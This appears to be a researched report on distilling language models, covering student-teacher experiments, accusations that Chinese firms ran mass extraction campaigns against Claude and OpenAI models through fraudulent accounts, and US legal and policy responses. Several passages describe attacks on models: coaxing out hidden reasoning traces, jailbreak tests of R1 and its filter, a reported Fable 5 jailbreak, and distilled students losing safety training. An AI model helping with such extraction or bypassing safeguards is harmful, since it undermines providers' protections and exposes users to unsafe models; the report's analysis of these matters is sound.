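The distilled 32B model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning on every test. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning recipe explains some of the gap on AIME, since the DAPO researchers later reached 50% with better settings, but that is still far below the distilled model's 72.6%. Smaller models gained even more from distillation. One 7B mathematics model reached only 22.3% on AIME with reinforcement learning alone, while a similar model reached 55.5% with distillation.

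Training the 32B student on two to three passes through the examples took about 2 × 10²¹ operations by the six-times rule. That is less than a thousandth of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and would cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000 at V3's cost per operation.

Other groups needed far less data. NovaSky's *Sky-T1* (2025) describes a student that a Berkeley team trained for $450, using traces from Alibaba's QwQ. Training took 19 hours on eight chips. According to NovaSky's *Sky T1 32B Preview*, the model's AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, above o1-preview's 40.0%, but it scored only 56.8% on GPQA, below o1-preview's 75.2%.

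Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32B model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, which they chose for difficulty, diversity and quality. The traces came from Google's Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), and a later version used traces from R1. The model beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The researchers raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop reasoning, which made it continue.

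AIME has only 30 questions a year, so some of these differences are less impressive than they look. The gain from "Wait" is two questions, and Sky-T1's lead over o1-preview is one. But Sky-T1 answered eight more questions correctly than its base model, which is too many to dismiss as luck. DeepSeek's figures are more reliable because it averaged 64 attempts at each question.

With so little data, the choice of examples matters a great deal. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) studies that choice in its own right.

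### Why the 2023 verdict did not hold for reasoning

The 2023 students had weaker base models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on the s1 experiment, argues that 1,000 examples are enough only because the ability to reason is already latent in the pretrained weights. The success of random rewards with a Qwen model supports this explanation, as does the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. Their LLaMA models had much less latent ability for fine-tuning to draw out.

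The newer data also showed student models how to work through a problem. R1's traces included plans, checks and corrections, while ChatGPT's conversations contained finished answers. DeepSeek kept only reasoning examples with correct answers, whereas nobody had checked most of the ChatGPT conversations.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that students learn the structure of a teacher's reasoning as well as its vocabulary. The researchers measured which sentences in a reasoning trace each model attended to most when reading later ones. After a 3B student trained on a 7B teacher's mathematics traces, the correlation between the two models' rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 to 0.78. The models already largely agreed before training, which fits the idea that distillation strengthens abilities the student already has.

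The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. In 2023, student models improved at the tasks their training data covered heavily. Three-quarters of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and code, and its students improved most on mathematics tests. DeepSeek's work resembled the narrow 2023 experiment on trivia, but it was larger and targeted more valuable skills.

### When a teacher helps, and when a better one stops helping

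Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the method more systematically. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining, as in Hinton's method. The researchers then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text. In outline:

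**Student's loss ≈ teacher's loss + copying error**

The copying error shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, but grows as the teacher gets better, because a strong teacher's predictions are harder for a weak student to match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mediocre teacher has a loss of 2.4 and its student has a copying error of 0.2, which gives the student a loss of 2.6. A better teacher with a loss of 2.2 might raise the error to 0.3, for a student loss of 2.5. An excellent teacher with a loss of 2.0 might raise it to 0.7, for a student loss of 2.7, which is worse than with the mediocre teacher.

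A student model can learn less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one, which researchers call the capacity gap. The gap depends on how well the student can learn, which is affected by its training data as well as its size. The teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss. A follower with a small model may therefore do better with a mid-sized teacher than with the leader's best model, while a follower with a large, well-trained model can make use of a stronger teacher.

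Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation produces a better student than ordinary pretraining if a teacher already exists and the student's compute budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary pretraining does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher just to produce one student, it should spend all its compute on pretraining the student instead.

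A follower that distills a leader's model doesn't pay to train the teacher, though someone still has to run it. For each token, the compute needed is approximately:

**Operations per token ≈ 6 × student's parameters + 2 × teacher's parameters**

With a 10-billion-parameter student and a 100-billion-parameter teacher, running the teacher takes 200 billion of the 260 billion operations. A rival using an API pays for the teacher's operations through the price of each answer.

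The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, but a rival fine-tuning on a closed model's text would face different conditions. The results apply more directly to firms that distill their own models or open-weight ones. The largest student was also small by current standards, and a model's loss on web text doesn't show how well it reasons.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but it calls the evidence patchy, and the saving depends heavily on the test. Results from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models suggest that a student needs several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. A follower that cared only about competition mathematics could therefore save far more compute than one that wanted a general model.

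For broader ability, Epoch AI relied on two indirect comparisons. The first is Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens, which is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The second is OpenAI's "mini" models, which respond so quickly that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Human preferences are weak evidence of equal ability, as the 2023 experiments showed, and the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks.

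These comparisons also measure different savings. Olmo 3 saved training text and the mini models saved parameters, and neither figure converts neatly into compute.

DeepSeek's experiment with the two 32B models allows a rough check on the reasoning stage alone. The reinforcement learning run had more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers per step. If those answers were as long on average as the distillation examples, writing them and training on them took about 7 × 10²¹ operations, roughly three to four times as many as fine-tuning the distilled model. The distilled model also scored 26 points higher on AIME. This comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1 and its examples, which a follower avoids when another firm has paid for the teacher.

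A saving of several times therefore seems plausible for a general model, and much larger savings are possible for narrow skills.

### What a student does not get

Small student models lose much more of some skills than others. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but did much worse on science and programming. It scored 33.8% on GPQA, a science test, which isn't far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Anyone judging the model by its mathematics results alone would greatly overestimate it. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match the teacher's broad abilities.

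Factual knowledge transfers poorly to student models of any size. A student can apply one method for checking an equation to thousands of problems, but it needs a separate example for each fact it doesn't know. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a student on facts it lacks may teach it to guess, because it learns to give confident answers without the knowledge behind them.

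The students' scores also depend on the base model. DeepSeek's distilled Llama 70B did slightly worse on AIME than its distilled Qwen 32B, despite having more than twice as many parameters. A follower that buys excellent traces still needs a good pretrained model to train on them.

Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning. A trace shows one successful path, but an agent working with software has to respond to error messages and other results of its own actions. It needs to practice the tasks themselves, and the follower has to build those tasks and a way to score them. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its distilled students substantially, but left that work to others. It also concluded that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

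### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues considered the teacher's ability a rough upper limit for a student that imitates it. There are several ways around that limit.

A student as large as its teacher can match or beat it, according to *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020). Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers, which the researchers' formula doesn't allow for.

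A developer can train one student on several teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech recognition models of the same design and averaged their predictions. A single model identified 58.9% of short sound segments correctly, the average of the ten identified 61.1%, and one student that learned from the average identified 60.8%. A follower that collects answers from several leading firms might benefit similarly, though those firms' models differ from one another much more than Hinton's did.

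Filtering works even with one teacher. R1 solves an AIME problem 79.8% of the time on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts it finds a correct answer to 90.0% of the problems. A developer with an answer key can keep only the correct attempts, so the student learns from examples better than the teacher's average work. Sky-T1 did slightly better than its teacher, QwQ, on GPQA and on difficult programming problems, but worse in mathematics.

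None of these experiments shows a follower passing the leader's best model in general ability through distillation alone. The students that passed their teachers did so by small margins or on particular tests. Reinforcement learning can improve a student further, but the follower then has to pay for much of the work that distillation was supposed to save.

### What happens to safety training

A student model can learn its teacher's caution if the training examples include it. In the 2023 experiments, students trained on more ChatGPT conversations produced less toxic text because they had copied ChatGPT's refusals of some requests.

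Data collected for reasoning contains much less of this. DeepSeek generated the reasoning examples for its students with an intermediate version of R1, before the final training stage, in which a reward model penalized unsafe answers. The examples therefore could not pass on what R1 learned in that stage. The 178,000 general examples may have included some refusals, but most of the data was mathematics and code.

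Hartman and colleagues, citing two earlier studies, write that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. They warn that exposed reasoning traces could therefore help others create dangerous models without such limits.

Some safeguards are separate from the model. DeepSeek runs R1 with a filter that checks conversations for suspicious words and has V3 review the ones it flags. The company tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports unsafe answers to 85.9% of these prompts without the filter and 4.3% with it. Those figures are for R1 itself, but a student would need its own filter because distillation copies only what a model writes.

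## Reported distillation campaigns and the evidence for them

Experiments show how much a student model can gain from a stronger one, but not whether followers have used the leaders' models this way. Most public evidence of such use consists of accusations by American companies and government agencies against Chinese firms. The American companies hold the logs, decide what to publish and compete with the firms they accuse.

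### The accusations in order

The first prominent accusation followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had got OpenAI's models to reveal reasoning traces that customers weren't supposed to see. In February 2026, Just Security reports, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

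On February 23, Anthropic published the first detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly collected examples of programming and of agents using tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning and to write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

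In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude AI model. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that the alleged extraction involved more than 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build Kimi K3.

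Three more accusations came in September. On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu), and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

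Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven firms of distillation: Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and the four Anthropic had already named. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. On September 30, OpenAI said it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of it to Moonshot.

These figures can't simply be added, because some cover the same weeks. If Alibaba's traffic in the June letter was spread evenly over the 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges took place in May or June and are probably also counted in the 151 million. The February and September figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover different periods, but Anthropic counted DeepSeek's later traffic for only 14 days. A higher figure may also mean that Anthropic got better at detecting distillation.

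### How the accusers identified the senders

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The accused firms reached Claude mostly through resellers that run large numbers of accounts under false identities, so the name on an account is weak evidence of who was using it.

To identify the senders, Anthropic compared network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies. In February, it said it had traced accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked MiniMax's traffic to the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is what a firm collecting training data might do, though ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

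Anthropic's identification of the firms is probably more reliable than its count of exchanges for each one. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic could therefore be right that all three firms took part but still assign many exchanges to the wrong firm.

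The counts also miss some of the data, because conversations gathered from other users would look like ordinary use in Anthropic's logs. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

OpenAI made a more limited claim. It saw the first signs of the campaign in early July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, it had identified 15,000 suspicious users, but it linked only a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot and was unsure whether the rest belonged to the same campaign. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to say more "for security reasons".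 In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI stressed that nobody had broken its encryption or got into a database.

Agreement among the accusers would be stronger evidence if they had worked separately. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information on suspected distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If one company misidentifies a reseller's customer, the others may repeat the mistake.

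Even a correct attribution normally shows only what a firm asked and what it received. The firm might have trained on the answers, used them to test its own model, passed them to customers or thrown them away. Anthropic reports, for example, that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

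The logs may provide more evidence in a few cases, because the firms used Claude for the training work itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning traces and score training data. If Anthropic has interpreted these requests correctly, they are good evidence that the firms trained on the data, but they don't show how much better the resulting models became.

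Some evidence also comes from outside the logs. Epoch AI describes a method that compares which words and phrases different models overuse. By this measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Some Chinese models also generate text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's reasoning traces. But AI-written text is now common on the web, so a model can come to resemble another without any deliberate campaign. Epoch AI's Anson Ho is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models may have been trained on DeepSeek's data.

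### Replies from the accused and from outside researchers

The accused firms have said little. None of the three firms in Anthropic's February report had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. DeepSeek's researchers had earlier said R1's success didn't depend on rivals' outputs. China's government rejected the accusation against Moonshot and insisted the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

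The White House's accusation against Moonshot drew the strongest criticism. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes AI experts who called it "political" and "reckless" and said officials had not backed it up. Some pointed to K3's technical innovations. That criticism came before the September reports, which contain much more detail, so it applies less strongly to them.

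Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not whether its logs are accurate. Anthropic's interest in export policy matters more to the credibility of its claims. It has long supported export controls on AI chips and used the February report to argue that Chinese firms' progress doesn't show that the controls have failed.

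The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and security, is sympathetic to the accusers, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) describes their numbers as allegations by the companies, not independently verified counts. The paper adds that using a reseller doesn't prove a customer is distilling.

### How much training data the exchanges could supply

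The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much data a firm obtained unless their length is also known. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens, assuming at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. Anthropic reported 13 million exchanges, which would put the average at about 7,700 tokens for the same total. The table applies that average to all the firms and compares the results with the roughly 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

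| Firm | Period | Exchanges | Tokens at 7,700 per exchange | Multiple of R1's distillation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.3 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 26 billion | 6.5 |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 100 billion | 25 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 3.1 billion | 0.8 |
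| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 222 billion | 55 |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | 290 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 177 billion | 44 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 26 billion | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 93 billion | 23 |

The true average could be quite different. In February, Lambert assumed an average of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since Ai2's Olmo 3 used only 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning and could reasonably have used ten times as many.

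But much of the raw text would be useless for training. Each exchange includes the request as well as the answer, and an agent working on a long task resends much of the same text at every step. DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens, by contrast, came from examples it had already selected. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up traces it had already collected, so they produced less new material than one would expect from their number.

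DeepSeek's February figure is the smallest. At 7,700 tokens per exchange, it comes to less than a third of the data used to distill R1. Lambert thought it would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and was probably the work of a small team. The low volume alone doesn't prove the effect would be negligible, because the s1 paper reported a large improvement in a model's mathematics from just 1,000 examples. But a large base model has more to learn than competition mathematics, and Lambert's judgment seems reasonable given the data he had.

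The counts in the September report are much larger than those from February. DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July, about 80 times its February total. Alibaba exchanged nearly 3 million messages with Claude on one of its busiest days. At that rate, it would pass the February total for all three firms in less than six days. If these counts are even roughly right, several firms now have far more of Claude's output than they would need for an ordinary fine-tuning dataset.

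### Whether distillation is the core of these firms' strategy

The American agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the firms' strategy. A large campaign shows that a firm values the data, but it doesn't show that the firm couldn't do without it, which should be true if distillation is the core of its strategy.

The exchanges in the two Anthropic reports come to about 0.2% and 1.1% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. These percentages understate the value of the exchanges, since a token of good reasoning late in training can matter much more than a token of web text, but they show that distillation can't have replaced pretraining.

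Distillation hasn't replaced experiments either. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. MiniMax and Zhipu likewise spend more on experiments than on final runs. A firm that mainly copied should need fewer experiments. But some of these experiments may test how to use the copied data. Lambert notes that training on a teacher model's outputs can unexpectedly make the student model worse, and that making it work is a research problem in itself.

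Reinforcement learning is a further obstacle, because most of its compute goes into the model's own attempts, which a teacher can't supply. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distillation helps most at the start of later training, especially when a firm enters a field where it has few examples of its own. The firm then has to generate more data, filter it and do extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation is becoming less important as the reinforcement learning stage grows. Followers can also learn from open-weight models without a secret campaign.

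The best evidence for the agencies' view is that the firms used Claude to do more than generate example answers. Anthropic says Alibaba had Claude help build reinforcement learning tasks and research network design, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. This kind of help could shorten the stage that Lambert says distillation can't replace. Anthropic also reports that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these firms collected, but it doesn't say how large the gains were.

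The advisory's details on DeepSeek weaken its case. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek took data from between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the 12 models came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives. The list also leaves out o1, the obvious source for the hidden reasoning that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking. The list is therefore poor evidence of how DeepSeek built the original R1.

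The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would have cost $240,000, adding only about 4% to DeepSeek's figure. Distillation mainly saves a follower the cost of developing the teacher model.

Changes in the gap between the two countries' best models don't show how much distillation has helped Chinese firms. By SCSP's approximate reading of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, though the agencies say the campaigns continued throughout that year. It narrowed to 5 points with Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Anthropic was recording its largest volumes. SCSP accepts that Chinese firms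 have made engineering advances and that benchmarks can't separate those from the effects of distillation.

Only the accused firms could properly measure how much distillation contributes, by training the same model with and without the American outputs. On the present evidence, distillation looks like a routine and valuable part of how several Chinese firms train their models, but not the main reason for their progress. Lambert went further in February, saying it wasn't crucial even in the later stages of training. That may understate its role at Alibaba, given how much the firm's reported volume of distillation has grown since.

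### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The accusation about Kimi K3 is the most specific because it links one student model to one teacher model. The agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that K3 had launched two weeks after Fable 5 went public on July 1, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record.

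Xian's dates omit an earlier release of Fable 5. The model first came out in early June, and restrictions on it took effect on June 12, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Moonshot therefore had about five weeks between that release and K3's announcement, with limited access for part of that time. Five weeks is too short for pretraining, but fine-tuning on example answers can take only days. Fable 5 can't have been the source of K3's basic abilities, but it could have made a late, minor contribution, though Lambert considers even that unlikely.

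Anthropic's own report also gives the claim little support. It covers the period up to August 2026 and describes campaigns against Claude's Opus models. Only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up. The agencies may have evidence from other sources, but Anthropic should have been the first to notice large-scale copying of its best model.

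It is much more plausible that K3 learned from Opus. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, and some of the 23 million it counted between May and July came early enough to be useful. Most of the activity OpenAI reported came too late for K3. If Moonshot was behind it and trained on the results, the first model to benefit would have been a later one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

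## Terms of service, law and government action against distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones, so a rival that distills one of those models usually breaks a contract. Whether the rival also breaks the law depends on how it got access to the model and which contracts and statutes limit that access, according to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026).

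### What the terms forbid

| Maker | What the terms or license restrict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Using the service to build a competing product or service, including training competing models |
| Google | Using the Gemini API to develop competing models |
| xAI | Using outputs to develop competing models |
| Meta, Llama 2 and 3 | Using outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family |
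| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Training on outputs is allowed, but a model released this way must have a name that begins with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Nothing, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Nothing specific to outputs |

Anthropic's clause covers the whole service, so a rival can break it without training on Claude's answers. In August 2025, *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API after finding that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test GPT-5. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms, but its public statement did not accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI called its use "industry standard" and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access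 for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Elon Musk made the clearest admission of distillation by the head of an American firm in 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI's Sam Altman. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, at least to some extent. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", but this is weaker evidence because he had an interest in making the practice look normal.

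### How strong each legal claim is

Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. A customer who accepts Anthropic's terms and then trains a rival model on Claude's answers has broken them. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and a firm that bought other people's transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, may never have accepted any terms covering them. Guan adds in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that federal law may override some of these clauses. The risk is greatest where a company uses a contract to claim control over copying that copyright law does not give it. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that a company suing for breach would also have to show who acted, through which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm.

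Copyright is an AI company's weakest claim against a distiller. American law protects a text only if a person contributed enough to it, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally isn't enough. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the office also rejected the argument that foreign distillation was a reason to change the law. Even if a model's answer qualified for protection, the AI company usually wouldn't own it. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* explains that providers normally transfer the rights in outputs to the user, who in this case is the distiller.

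A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers don't fit that description well, because anyone with an account can get them. The nearest precedent Sokhansanj discusses is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim that the defendant had scraped enough life insurance quotes to reproduce a valuable part of a private database. But that case also involved allegations of copied software code, and a model's answers aren't records from a database.

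Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that a trade secret claim would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning traces, but that there was no evidence of this. In September, OpenAI reported a campaign aimed at those traces. If OpenAI can prove who was behind it and what they obtained, it may have a better trade secret claim than any AI company had that summer.

Providers might also be able to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law concerns whether people may enter a part of a computer system, not why they enter it. A customer who uses a valid account for a forbidden purpose therefore generally doesn't violate it. A firm that returns under a false name after the provider has blocked it has a weaker defense. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the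 convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Sokhansanj considers this law the most promising basis for legal action against mass distillation.

False accounts might also support a fraud claim. The provider would typically have to show that it relied on a lie about the customer's identity and suffered a loss as a result. The false identities are among the best-documented parts of the accusations, but resellers probably told many of the lies, and the harm from a rival's better model would be hard to quantify.

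No court appears to have decided whether distilling a rival's language model is unlawful. Sokhansanj mentions one suit that included a trade secret claim based on jailbreaking, but it settled before a ruling on the merits. The main obstacle to suing Chinese firms is that they are abroad. The litigator Sarah Tishler told the *New York Times* that conduct outside the United States would be "very challenging" to address through an American court, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. American firms are easier to sue, but a plaintiff would probably have to hand over records of its own training, which would be awkward if Musk is right about how common distillation is. Suing is also much slower than closing the distiller's account.

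### The charge of inconsistency

Critics find it hypocritical that companies which trained on other people's writing without permission now object when rivals train on their models' outputs. Sokhansanj argues that AI developers have learned from published research, open-source software and their users' data, so giving them broad rights over what others learn from their models would concentrate the industry further.

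The usual reply is that the problem is how the distillers got access. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models. This reply is convincing against firms that use false identities, but less so against firms that only break terms of service, since many websites' terms also forbid scraping.

Anthropic's own record further complicates the issue. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but building a library from pirated copies was not. The company's later settlement with authors was therefore also about how it had obtained the books.

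### What Washington has done

On April 23, 2026, Kratsios issued a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them, but only to "explore" ways to hold foreign firms accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

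Congress has considered stronger measures, including adding distillers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a license to export to firms on that list. Representative Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House in April, and Senators Hagerty and Kim introduced the *BLADE Act* (2026) in the Senate in August with two colleagues.

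| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add each firm | The Commerce Department must add each firm it identifies |
| Blocking a firm's property in the US | The president may do this | The president must do this |
| Waiver | Not needed, since sanctions are optional | The president may waive either measure in the national interest |
| Progress | Passed committee 43–0 on April 22 | Went to the Banking Committee on August 5 |

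*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), an announcement from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes the bill as authorizing sanctions, but its text requires them unless the president waives them. Just Security prefers the House's approach because a president who can postpone sanctions can use them to bargain.

The Senate bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" is also much broader than hacking law. It covers anyone who trains a model on another's outputs in breach of terms that specifically forbid this, even if they use a genuine account in their own name. A model's owner could therefore decide through its terms which conduct exposes a foreign firm to sanctions. The bill applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so it could cover a French start-up as well as a Chinese one. It would not apply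 to xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, because xAI is American.

Officials could infer a firm's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, or from its coordinated use of many accounts. The bill would also penalize foreign resellers who knowingly help firms in China, Russia and certain other countries get around a provider's location limits. It would exempt services that only disguise a user's location so that people can speak freely online.

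Neither bill appears to have become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House version. A third, milder bill appeared in October. It would have the federal standards institute, NIST, help counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

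The Commerce Department could have put distillers on the Entity List without a new law, but it did not. In June, Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported that a government committee had approved new listings that the department had not published. Calcalist reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions or listing after the accusation against Moonshot in July. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that no such listing had followed by mid-October.

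Since November 19, the department has required a license for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The rule targets a way around the chip export controls, but it also affects several of the firms accused of distillation.

### The June controls on Fable and Mythos

In its most drastic restriction on a model, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was apparently not about distillation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

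Officials did not specify their security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that a demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could also find them.

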